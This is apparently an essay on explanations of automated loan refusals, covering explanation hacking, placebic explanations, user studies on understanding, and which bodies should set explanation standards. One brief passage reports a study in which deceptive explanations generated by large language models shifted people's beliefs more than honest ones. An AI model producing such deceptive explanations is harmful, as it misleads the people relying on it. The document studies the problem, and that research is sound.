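Scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which isn't true of any real gas, yet it explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses Fleisher's 2022 defence of explanation tools, which argues that feature attributions are idealisations too, since they simplify a complicated model, identify the features that made a difference and focus on one pattern in its behaviour. If false models can give people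 real understanding in physics, an attribution's imperfect match with the black box doesn't prevent it from doing the same.

The premise about physics is hard to dispute, but not every deliberate falsehood works as well as the gas law. Sullivan's counterexample is a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the spread of nitrogen from roads was capped at 5 kilometres in the model, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

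On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Interactions between particles hardly matter in a gas at low pressure and high temperature, but the distance that road pollution travels mattered a great deal to who got the blame. Sullivan turns this into several possible tests for explanations, including this one:

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every group *Y* of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant

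Here *b* is the black box's decision and *X* is the full set of features. The decision must stay the same if the lender removes any of the features it left out of the explanation. This is close to a pass-or-fail version of sufficiency, so in the original loan illustration no letter with only two reasons passes. A letter that cites history, utilisation and the missed payment passes, because the lender would still have refused the applicant without the inquiries. Fleisher's claim that attributions mark what made the difference is therefore true of only some attributions, and a lender can find out which. Sullivan concludes that the leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations are prone to fail as idealisations, and suggests ways to repair them.

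Lender B would also fail the test if it gave her history and utilisation as its reasons, because her score without the district is −4 and she would have got the loan. But a lender can pass the test and still hide a factor that counted against the applicant. Suppose the original lender had also added 2 points for her district, for a score of 3.5. Without the district she would score 1.5, and the lender would still refuse her. It could therefore leave the district out of its explanation and still pass, although she might well want to contest it.

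A blog post from Cardiff University defends simplified explanations on similar grounds. It argues that an omission does harm only when it changes which intervention the explanation points to, as when the gas law wrongly implies that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion. This is a good rule for someone who wants to know what to change. It wouldn't require the lender to mention the district either, since moving house wouldn't have got her the loan. What a lender may leave out depends on the explanation's purpose, so Sullivan begins by asking about that.

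Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. A loan applicant has no such knowledge of a credit model. The comparison with physics therefore supports the lender only if the lender tells the applicant roughly where its explanation stops being reliable.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem lies in who does the explaining. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. But a bank that has refused an applicant knows the applicant might use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give one that the applicant can't contest.

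Their argument starts from the law's expectation that explanations will build trust and allow people to act. An explanation can do this only if it is correct. Someone who gives false explanations eventually loses the trust of people they deal with repeatedly, but many applicants deal with a lender only once. An outsider also cannot easily show that the lender's explanation is wrong, because a complicated black box has no single true reason for its decision. The lender can influence the explanation by choosing the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself.

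Bordt and colleagues show how much explanations of the same decision can vary. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black box allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In a test on a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but a standard attribution method gave different explanations for a case on which they agreed.

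An outside examiner could check explanations against the model only if allowed to run cases through it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its results for different groups. They therefore consider post-hoc explanations either impossible to check or unnecessary when interests conflict.

These results show that lenders have a great deal of choice in how they explain a refusal, even though every one of those hundred counterfactuals is true of the model. A regulator could restrict that choice by requiring each lender to commit to a method, settings and reference data before it knows whose refusal it will have to explain. The method needn't be uniquely correct for this to work. The lender would still choose its own model, but it could no longer pick a convenient explanation for each applicant.

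Explanations become redundant only for the examiner, who can run files through the bank's model. An applicant can't do that, and she still needs a way to find errors in her own file. The bank shares her interest in finding them, because it loses a good customer if an error isn't corrected. Their interests conflict most when the true reason for a decision is embarrassing or possibly illegal, so an examiner should look for omissions in those cases.

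Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the deployer no discretion must forbid black boxes. They expect readable models to be harder to abuse, though they know of no research that has tested this. A readable model wouldn't remove the problem, because even though Lender B's model fits in a short table, Lender B can still choose which true sentence to send.

### Explanation hacking

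*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns that when a company tells people what they could change to get a better decision, it can choose, from many true explanations, one they will find agreeable. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the one that gives the result they want. Suppose a lender truthfully cites an applicant's debt, although her age counted for more. The explanation directs her to reduce her debt rather than question the decision. Sullivan also notes that explanation tools can make an unfair model look fair.

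A lender can select explanations this way without bad intent. It might program its software to suggest only changes that people can realistically make, and the software would then never mention age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding instead. That seems too strict if it means withholding practical advice, since an applicant who wants a loan next year needs to hear about her debt. She is misled only if she thinks the easiest thing to change was the main reason for the decision. The lender can prevent this by adding, "This is the quickest thing to change, but it was not the main reason for our decision."

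### Explanations with nothing in them

A lender might not need to choose its reasons so carefully if people are satisfied with any sentence that contains the word "because". The best-known evidence for this comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university copying machine in New York and asked to go first. Some heard no reason. Others heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

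| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. The groups were small, and the jump from 60% to 93% represents only five people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) tried to repeat the experiment in two studies, with 42 and 96 people, and didn't reproduce the result. It also found that people paid attention to the content of the reason, since they agreed less often when it was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick".

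Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a mock nutrition app. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Participants rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations on a five-point scale. The median was 3 in the group given no explanations, 4 in the group given empty ones and 5 in the group given real ones. Eight people in the empty group felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the group that had been told something about it. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four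 people in each of the other groups did. Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, so these results justify little more than a larger study.

Newer experiments on bad explanations have had mixed results. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it came with none, and they tended to go with their own intuition. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), an image-classification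 experiment, found that weak explanations led people to underestimate how accurate a system was.

People may be easier to mislead when they have no view of their own. That would put loan applicants at risk, because they usually don't know how a lender's model works. But applicants may be harder to mislead because a refused loan is a serious matter, and the empty reason at the copying machine stopped working once the favour became larger. None of these experiments tested whether a refusal letter with an empty reason stops applicants from contesting the decision.

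A lender can't show that its letters are honest by reporting that customers find them satisfactory. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. If applicants rate the lender's letter no higher than "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria," its content has added nothing to their satisfaction.

### What an honest letter would say

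For the original refusal, the lender could write: "We refused your loan because we estimated your risk of default at 82%, and our limit is about 12%. A missed payment, many recent credit applications, and a short credit history combined with high card use all raised the estimate. Low card use would have been enough for approval, but correcting the missed payment alone would not have been. We mention card use because it is the quickest to change, not because it counted most."

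This letter states the rule the lender used to choose its advice and leaves out nothing that decided the case. If the lender had dozens of features and had to omit some, it could add, "Other facts also counted against you, and we will list them if you ask." A scoring model leaves little uncertainty about a past decision, but a language model can leave a lot. A lender whose language model recommended refusal in nine out of ten runs should say so, because the applicant might reasonably ask for a person to review her case.

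Caveats make letters longer and harder to read. A list of every setting and margin of error would bury the sentence about card use, and the Court of Justice has held that an explanation must be concise. Caveats can also protect the lender instead of informing the applicant. "Other factors may have contributed" is true of almost any refusal, and the applicant can do nothing with it.

The lender can meet most of this objection by including only the caveats that could change what the applicant does. She will act differently if she knows that the advice doesn't address the main reason for the decision, or that the lender has left reasons out. The name of the explanation method won't change what she does, so it can stay in the lender's records for a regulator. Some caveats make an explanation more informative, such as the limits on a model's behaviour that Günther and colleagues studied.

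A stated rule also makes honesty easier to check, because nobody has to prove a motive. An examiner can read a thousand letters and see whether the lender followed its rule even when the result was awkward. But a lender could adopt a convenient rule and be open about it. If Lender B wrote, "We mention only things you can easily change," it would no longer be pretending that card use was the only reason, but the applicant would still not know that her district was a factor.

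## Whether the recipient understands and can use it

Suppose the refused applicant receives an honest and faithful letter that cites "high card utilisation". The lender means that she owes a large share of her card limit. She thinks it means she uses the card too often, so she stops using it for six months and pays only the monthly minimum. Neither she nor the person who wrote the letter realises that she has misunderstood it.

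Intelligibility is the degree to which the intended recipient can understand an explanation. It depends on the reader as well as the wording, since a loan officer can correctly read a rejection letter that the applicant misreads. A reader can also feel informed without having understood. To check whether the applicant has understood, the lender has to ask her a question with a right answer, such as whether using her credit card less often would get her the loan. If the lender asks only whether the letter was clear, she may say yes even if she misread it. An authority therefore can't tell just by reading a letter whether it meets the legal requirement that explanations be concise and intelligible.

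### Understandable is not the same as accurate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats understanding and accuracy as separate requirements. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for its explainable systems:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
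- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The meaningful principle is narrower than the Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful", which also requires information to be useful, relevant and important. Lender B's original letter, which gave a missed payment as the reason although the lender's model had not used it, would satisfy the meaningful principle but fail the accuracy principle. The complete scoring formula would be accurate, but for most applicants it would fail the meaningful principle.

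Even when everything in an explanation is true, adding detail to make it more accurate can make it harder to follow. Phillips and colleagues accept less detail for some audiences and purposes. Their example is a tornado warning, which doesn't explain why forecasters issued it but gets people to take shelter quickly. An applicant who is refused a loan has weeks to read the letter, so the lender has less excuse for being brief. But Phillips and colleagues also describe an experiment on house prices in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the fuller version gave them too much information.

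There are several ways to test understanding. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and its output, and predicts how a particular change to the input would affect the output. A refused applicant mostly needs to be able to do the latter, because she wants to know how correcting an error or lowering her card balance would affect the decision.

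### What legal experts thought of four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty people, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. Most were academics, as far as the researchers knew.

Each expert played the in-house legal adviser of an imaginary bank, whose model the researchers had trained on German credit data. All the experts received general information about the model and a chart of its overall behaviour, and each judged two of three explanations of individual decisions.

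| Explanation | What it showed | Experts | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | How much each feature counted on average | 9 | Unhelpful, with nothing about the customer's own case |
| Local SHAP | Each feature's share in this customer's result | 8 | Divided on whether it was clear and whether it would help the customer contest |
| DiCE | Two altered files that the model would have approved | 6 | Useful on the deciding features, and just good enough for contesting |
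| LORE | The rule behind the refusal, and a rule that would have led to approval | 4 | Anything from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" |

The experts judged the explanations hard to understand, and some had trouble themselves. They said the explanations lacked information about how much each feature affected the result, where the thresholds were, and what changes other than the suggested ones would do. One wrote that DiCE seemed "great to make a customer happy" but hadn't helped assess the risk of discrimination. Most thought neither DiCE nor local SHAP would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Two interviewees wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as explain it.

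The interviewees agreed most on format and scope. They preferred explanations of the individual decision to the global chart, although some wanted both, and they generally favoured plain text combined with graphics. It made little difference to them whether the bank had refused a customer who really was a high risk or had refused one by mistake.

Participants disagreed about whether altered files are easy to understand and whether the bank's interests conflict with the customer's. Nobody mentioned such a conflict in the questionnaire, but one interviewee saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The questionnaire had asked participants to assume that the bank was truthful, which may explain why so few were worried.

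State and colleagues couldn't say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. They concluded that compliance depends on how well an explanation lets people exercise their rights. They acknowledge that they recruited a small sample of experts from their own professional networks and asked some leading questions. The experts are well placed to say what a customer would need for a legal challenge, but their opinions about what the average customer would understand are weaker evidence because nobody tested any customers.

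### Whether explanations improve understanding

Researchers rarely test explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite a 2023 survey which found that only about a fifth of the methods had been tested this way.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested 189 people in the United States on a task few of them knew. The participants chose the age at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money overall. They practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group of 63 also received real explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another 63 received empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The remaining 63 received no explanations. Everyone then did ten more cases without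 help.

| | Average error in the test | Compared with real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanations | 2.52 years | |
| No explanations | 2.87 years | *p* = 0.073 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years | *p* = 0.0025 |

The type of explanation accounted for about 6% of the variation in error. Real explanations led to clearly less error than empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation could have been due to chance. They also led to higher accuracy bonuses than either alternative, on a scale that treated all errors of four years or more alike. The benefit was modest even though participants could practise, whereas a refused applicant usually gets one letter.

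Yet the participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty. Those who did well in the test gave the practice section higher ratings, whichever group they were in. A lender that surveyed its customers might similarly find that approved applicants liked its explanations best.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. AI explanations improved their performance. But these people were using a system's advice, whereas someone who has just been refused a loan has to understand a decision about herself, and may be upset or inclined to disbelieve it.

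### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can raise people's confidence in their understanding more than they improve the understanding itself. Shymanski and colleagues report a 2021 experiment by Chromik and others in which people who had seen too few explanations of individual decisions overestimated how well they understood a system. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

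*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found a similar gap. When the researchers added noise to a system's estimates, people predicted its output significantly less well but rated it just as predictable as before. They also rated the system as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, although both contained the same information.

This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained AI systems, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and their trust by 0.26. The text may well have helped them, but these ratings can't establish that, because the applicant who put her card in a drawer would also have rated her letter highly.

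False confidence can also stop people from asking further questions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a tendency for people to stop looking for a better explanation once they have been given one, and to accept it more readily when it matches their first guess. If the applicant already blames her missed payment, she may stop asking questions after receiving a letter that mentions only that payment.

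### Finding an error, changing course or contesting

According to the studies reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people seem to find counterfactuals more practical than lists of features, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that ignores a person's needs may be worse than a list. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in Japan in which people imagined being refused a loan and rated their willingness to make five possible changes. Their willingness was moderately correlated with the cost of the change. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, so it doesn't show whether they would carry out a change that takes months, such as paying down a credit card.

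Another approach lets people try out changes themselves. *GAM Coach* (2023) tested such a tool with 41 American crowdworkers, using data from a real lending site. Participants liked being able to ask what-if questions, but the tool sometimes confused them by suggesting plans that made no intuitive sense, as *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports.

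*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also recommends letting people test a limited number of changes they choose, mainly because a counterfactual the lender chooses is a poor way to find errors in data or computation. An applicant who thinks the missed payment is a mistake could ask what the decision would be without it, even if the lender's counterfactual did not include it.

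An explanation that conflicts with common sense doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that it shows at most that the model makes errors somewhere near this case. Suppose a loan applicant discovers that the model would have approved her if she had missed more payments. The model is almost certainly flawed, but she may still be a bad risk. This objection matters less if she only wants a person to review her file, since she can ask for that without proving an error. It doesn't apply if the explanation reveals a factor that the lender had no right to use.

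The conclusions about errors and contesting decisions come from argument rather than experiment. None of the experiments above followed refused applicants through a real complaint, so they can't show whether a better explanation would have helped anyone win one.

### Three notices for the refused applicant

The lender in the loan illustration could send any of these notices:

- **A list of factors:** "Missed payment; many recent credit inquiries; short credit history; high card utilisation."
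- **A counterfactual:** "If your card utilisation had been low, we would have approved the loan."
- **A table of weights:** "Missed payment 3; recent inquiries 2.5; short credit history 2; high card utilisation 2. Your score was 1.5, and we refuse anyone above −2."

A counterfactual simulation test can compare the notices, using the ten ways to improve one or two of the applicant's features. Eight of these changes would get her the loan. For each notice, the table below shows how many of the ten results she would predict correctly if she took it at face value, and what else she could do with it.

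| Notice | Correct predictions | If the missed payment is an error | If she wants to qualify next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of factors | 2 or 8 | She knows to check it, but not whether correcting it would be enough | She has four things to work on, but doesn't know which would be enough |
| Counterfactual | 6 | She has no reason to check it | She knows that paying down her card would have worked |
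| Table of weights | 8 | She can check it, and work out that correcting it would leave her at −1.5 | She wrongly concludes that paying down her card wouldn't be enough |

How accurately she predicts decisions from the list depends on how she reads it. If she thinks she has to fix all four problems, she predicts ten refusals and gets two right. If she thinks fixing any one is enough, she predicts ten approvals and gets eight right. The list is best used as a set of things to check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) supports naming every reason, or at least stating that more than one applies, because an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again.

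With the counterfactual, she gets six right if she assumes that only her card utilisation matters. That is easy to assume, but it goes beyond what the lender wrote. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people's natural reading of a counterfactual can be false for a complex model, and proposes adding a card that gives a correct interpretation. Here, the card could state that other changes would also have led to approval.

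The table of weights has the most detail, but it splits the 4 joint points between history and utilisation, so it misleads her about the easiest solution. She wrongly calculates that low utilisation would leave her at −0.5, which is still a refusal, and makes the same mistake about a long credit history. If the lender listed the pair as one factor and added that improving either would remove all 4 points, she could predict all ten results.

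SHAP's importance weights ranked the loan amount first in all four refused loans that *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) displays. A borrower who saw that ranking still couldn't tell whether the lender would have approved a smaller loan.

The weights did better than the counterfactual in the prediction test, but only the counterfactual gives this applicant a single step that would have worked. A regulator testing notices should therefore ask about the changes applicants are likely to make or dispute, not just count correct predictions. It should also test real applicants, because many won't do the arithmetic. None of the notices would help the applicant argue that the lender shouldn't count recent inquiries, because none explains why the lender counts them.

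### A right that few people can use

Even an applicant who understands the notice must still challenge the decision. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object that a right to explanation puts the main burden of challenging bad decisions on the people affected. They point out that ordinary requests for personal data already take much time and persistence, and that mostly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Legal aid is scarce, and data protection authorities may lack the staff and expertise to help.

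They call the result a "transparency fallacy", in which the right looks like a remedy but changes nothing. They compare it with online consent, which was supposed to protect privacy and now mostly means ticking a box under terms nobody reads. CK's case supports them, since more than five years passed between her first court victory and the Court of Justice's ruling.

*Slave to the Algorithm?* adds that explanations may work worst for the people who want them most. Someone who thinks a decision is odd may have an unusual file, and simplified models of a black box tend to leave out unusual cases. Edwards and Veale noted that nobody had studied whether this happens. It is less of a concern when a lender explains a decision by testing changes to the applicant's file on its actual model.

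One reply is to divide the explanation into layers. The applicant would first see a short letter, and could then open a fuller account and pass a technical record to an adviser. An interviewee in the explanation dialogues proposed this, and State and colleagues suggest it to provide more information without making the explanation harder to understand. Layering saves the applicant reading time, but it doesn't help her write a complaint or pay a lawyer. It also lets the lender choose what she sees first. If Lender B mentions the applicant's district only on the third screen, most applicants will never find out that it affected the decision. The letter should therefore include every main reason, however short it is.

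Advocates and regulators can do more of the work of understanding and using an explanation. An adviser who handles many refusals could use a table of weights that would confuse most applicants, which is one advantage of Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts. People can also act together through an authority, as the Uber drivers did. But this help may not be available, and experts aren't always good at explaining. Phillips and colleagues cite research which found that most types of explanation forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand.

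Explanations for groups could reveal discrimination that individual challenges miss. People could pool their explanations, but Edwards and Veale point out that organising this would be another burden. When volunteers installed a tool to track targeted political advertising during a British general election, they gathered only a partial and unrepresentative sample.

A lender could instead publish figures for groups without being asked. Lender B could report its refusal rate in each district for people with the same credit record, and a residents' association could use the figures even if none of its members had kept a refusal letter.

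## Who has the authority to set the standard

Testing Lender B's model can't determine whether its letters should mention the applicant's district. Tests can show that the district added 4 points to her score, and that low card use would also have got her the loan. Whoever writes the rule about the letter has to choose one of these facts or require both.

Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about measures of faithfulness when they deny that picking one is "a neutral measurement choice". Applied to explanations in general, the argument has five premises:

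1. A decision often has several accurate explanations with different contents.
2. A notice that people can read has room for only some of them.
3. Accuracy can't select among them, because they are all accurate.
4. Any other ground for selecting puts one use of the notice, or one group of people, ahead of another. That is a value judgement.
5. When a value judgement binds people who didn't make it, someone has to be entitled to make it for them.

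If the premises hold, measurement can't set the standard by itself, and someone needs the authority to do so.

It is well established that one decision can have several competing, accurate explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals per person in one credit dataset. The premise that an explanation lacks room for every factor is weaker, because a lender can name every feature in a four-feature model, though not in a fifty-feature one. Even a complete list has to put one feature first.

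A critic could accept that accuracy doesn't decide the matter and propose measuring usefulness instead. Suppose a regulator tries two notices, each on 1,000 refused applicants, with these invented results:

| | Found an error in their file | Got a loan within a year |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts to check | 40 | 180 |
| Advice about card use | 10 | 300 |

The list leads to 30 more corrected files, and the advice to 120 more loans. The list is better only if a corrected file is worth more than four loans. An experiment can measure every number in the table, but not how many loans a corrected file is worth.

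A law's purpose sometimes settles how to weigh the competing aims of an explanation. The Court of Justice, for example, tied the GDPR's right to an explanation to contesting decisions. But in such cases legislators and judges have already made the value judgement, as the argument says somebody must. American law leaves more open because it gives several aims without ranking them. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress wanted refusal notices to discourage discrimination, to educate applicants and let them correct mistakes, and to improve competition between lenders.

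The last premise needs a limit, since a lender doesn't need anyone's permission to choose a friendly tone. But leaving the whole standard to competition between lenders, as with interest rates, would probably not work, because people choose a lender in the hope of getting a loan and few will compare refusal letters beforehand. The applicant is bound by whatever standard applies to the letter she gets, so Lazar's requirement that power be authorised by the people subject to it has some force here.

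The argument leaves open who should have the authority to set the standard, but five criteria help compare the candidates: how well they know the system, how well they know what recipients need, whether they gain from a weak standard, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they would treat similar cases alike.

### Legislators: a detailed rule or an open word

Of the bodies that could set the standard, a legislature has the best claim to rank the purposes of an explanation, because voters can remove its members, but it is also the least likely to understand a credit model.

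Congress has written both open-ended and detailed rules for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires "specific reasons" but does not define the phrase. Under the far more detailed Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit score must disclose the key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. The lender generally lists no more than four factors, but may add a fifth if the number of inquiries is a key factor.

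Even this rule leaves a choice of method. Shapley values and resetting each feature on its own both rank factors by their effect on the score, but in the loan example they rank opposite pairs of factors first.

Still, an examiner can check compliance with the four-factor rule by counting, without a theory of explanation, and applicants can compare notices from two lenders. But the rule assumes a score with separable factors, so it fits a language model's recommendation badly, and only Congress can rewrite it. An open term like the GDPR's "meaningful" is easier to apply to new technology, but it leaves the judgement to whoever has to interpret it next.

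### Courts and the case for a vague law

In *The legally mandated approximate language about AI*, Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen (2018) think the EU's legislators were right to leave "explanation" undefined. They call the GDPR's vagueness "a feature of the text as a legal document, not a bug". They think nobody could define an adequate explanation of a machine-learning model in advance, so they want companies and the people affected to argue about particular decisions, ultimately in court. The legal standard would then develop along with the technology.

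Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen describe an explanation as an enthymeme, an argument with some premises left unstated. For example, "We refused you because your card use was too high" fits both a model in which high card use is enough for a refusal and the model in the loan illustration, where card use matters only together with a short history. They borrow the term "crater" for the range of ways to fill in the missing premises. If the crater is too large for the applicant to argue against the decision, the lender has to say more. The acceptable size depends on the dispute and on who is listening, so no engineer can set it beforehand.

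This relies on a theory from psychology that people reason mainly to win arguments. A group can still get closer to the truth than its members would alone, because each side looks hard for faults in the other's case. Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen compare the process to scientists trying to refute a hypothesis, with the courts in place of the laboratory.

They don't defend every vague phrase. A bare right to "an explanation" might have let a lender answer that an "industry standard" algorithm rated the applicant a high risk. They think a right to information about the "logic involved" rules out this answer, because an appeal to authority isn't logic. The text is fairly definite about what the information must cover, though it is vague about the form.

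The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment gives them some support, because it linked the information to the right to contest a decision, as they had seven years earlier. But that delay is also the main objection. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* describes a debate that lasted until the ruling over whether the right to an explanation existed at all. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, 81 months before the February 2025 judgment. A lender that refused 1,000 people a month would have sent 81,000 letters before it knew what they had to contain.

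Legal argument also works best when both sides have similar resources. A refused applicant may have to spend more on a lawyer than she wanted to borrow, while the bank already employs several. Courts hear only the disputes that people bring, and an applicant whose refusal letter gives a plausible but false explanation has no reason to sue.

Courts can also reach uneven results. A German court ordered an individual explanation of the factors in a credit score, while Austria's highest administrative court left open whether a credit bureau must disclose the statistics behind a score. Higher courts can resolve such differences, but only after more litigation.

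### Regulators: quick guidance, quickly withdrawn

A regulator can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In May 2022 the CFPB advised the agencies that enforce consumer finance law that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Not understanding its own method is no defence for a lender. In a note, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This comes close to Douglas's position without banning black boxes.

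The CFPB's sample refusal form includes a checklist of common reasons. Sixteen months later, in *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the list if the real one was missing. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop.

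A lender can learn more from these examples than from any definition of "specific". A court could have provided each example only if someone had sued over it. The examples also helped keep enforcement consistent, since state attorneys general, banking regulators and several federal agencies all enforce federal lending law and might otherwise interpret it differently.

But the circulars were policy statements that bound nobody outside the bureau. Capurso and Gess, writing in the *Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor*, saw CFPB guidance on these notices as part of a push for lenders to give more specific reasons than they traditionally had.

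On 12 May 2025, under a new administration, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three reasons for the whole list:

- The bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance less burdensome.
- It was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, so it had less need for guidance.
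- Nobody's reliance on the documents was a strong enough reason to keep them, because guidance generally doesn't bind anyone.

The bureau also objected that much of its earlier guidance had burdened companies without the public consultation that a binding rule requires. That complaint is fair when a body wants to settle a value judgement for everyone. It has little force against the core of the 2022 circular, which restated duties already in the statute and Regulation B, but more against the examples about professions and shops, which drew new conclusions from those duties.

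The duties themselves remain in force. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists the rule's subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notification requirements in place. A lender that writes "insufficient projected income" about someone's profession may therefore still be breaking the law, but it can no longer learn this from current guidance, and the federal bureau has announced that it will enforce less. The bureau withdrew the 2023 circular after less than twenty months, but it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", so the guidance could return just as quickly.

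### Technical standards bodies

The EU often leaves technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards. Their AI committee brings together engineers and other specialists from many countries, who can write a test precise enough for a laboratory to run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the AI Act and, if it is satisfied, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

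CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first standard written for the Act. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard sets out how a provider, the company that supplies an AI system, should manage quality, the subject of Article 17. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026. A lender that buys a credit model from a certified supplier may get better documentation, but the standard doesn't cover what the lender should write to a refused applicant.

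The rest of the programme is unlikely to fill that gap. In its formal request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which deal with matters such as data quality, human oversight and the information that providers give deployers. But the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation is in Article 86. A standard could help a deployer obtain the facts for an explanation without settling which of them the applicant should receive.

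It may be good that the committee hasn't taken on that question. If it set a standard requiring lenders to rank reasons by Shapley value, it would be deciding that dividing up joint effects matters more than pointing applicants to the easiest correction, and few of those applicants would know the committee existed.

It also matters who takes part in writing the standards. Groups from outside industry do take part. The consumer group ANEC has worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the European Trade Union Confederation joined a committee meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. But the European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the process, after the complainant questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules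 and the range of experts on the committee.

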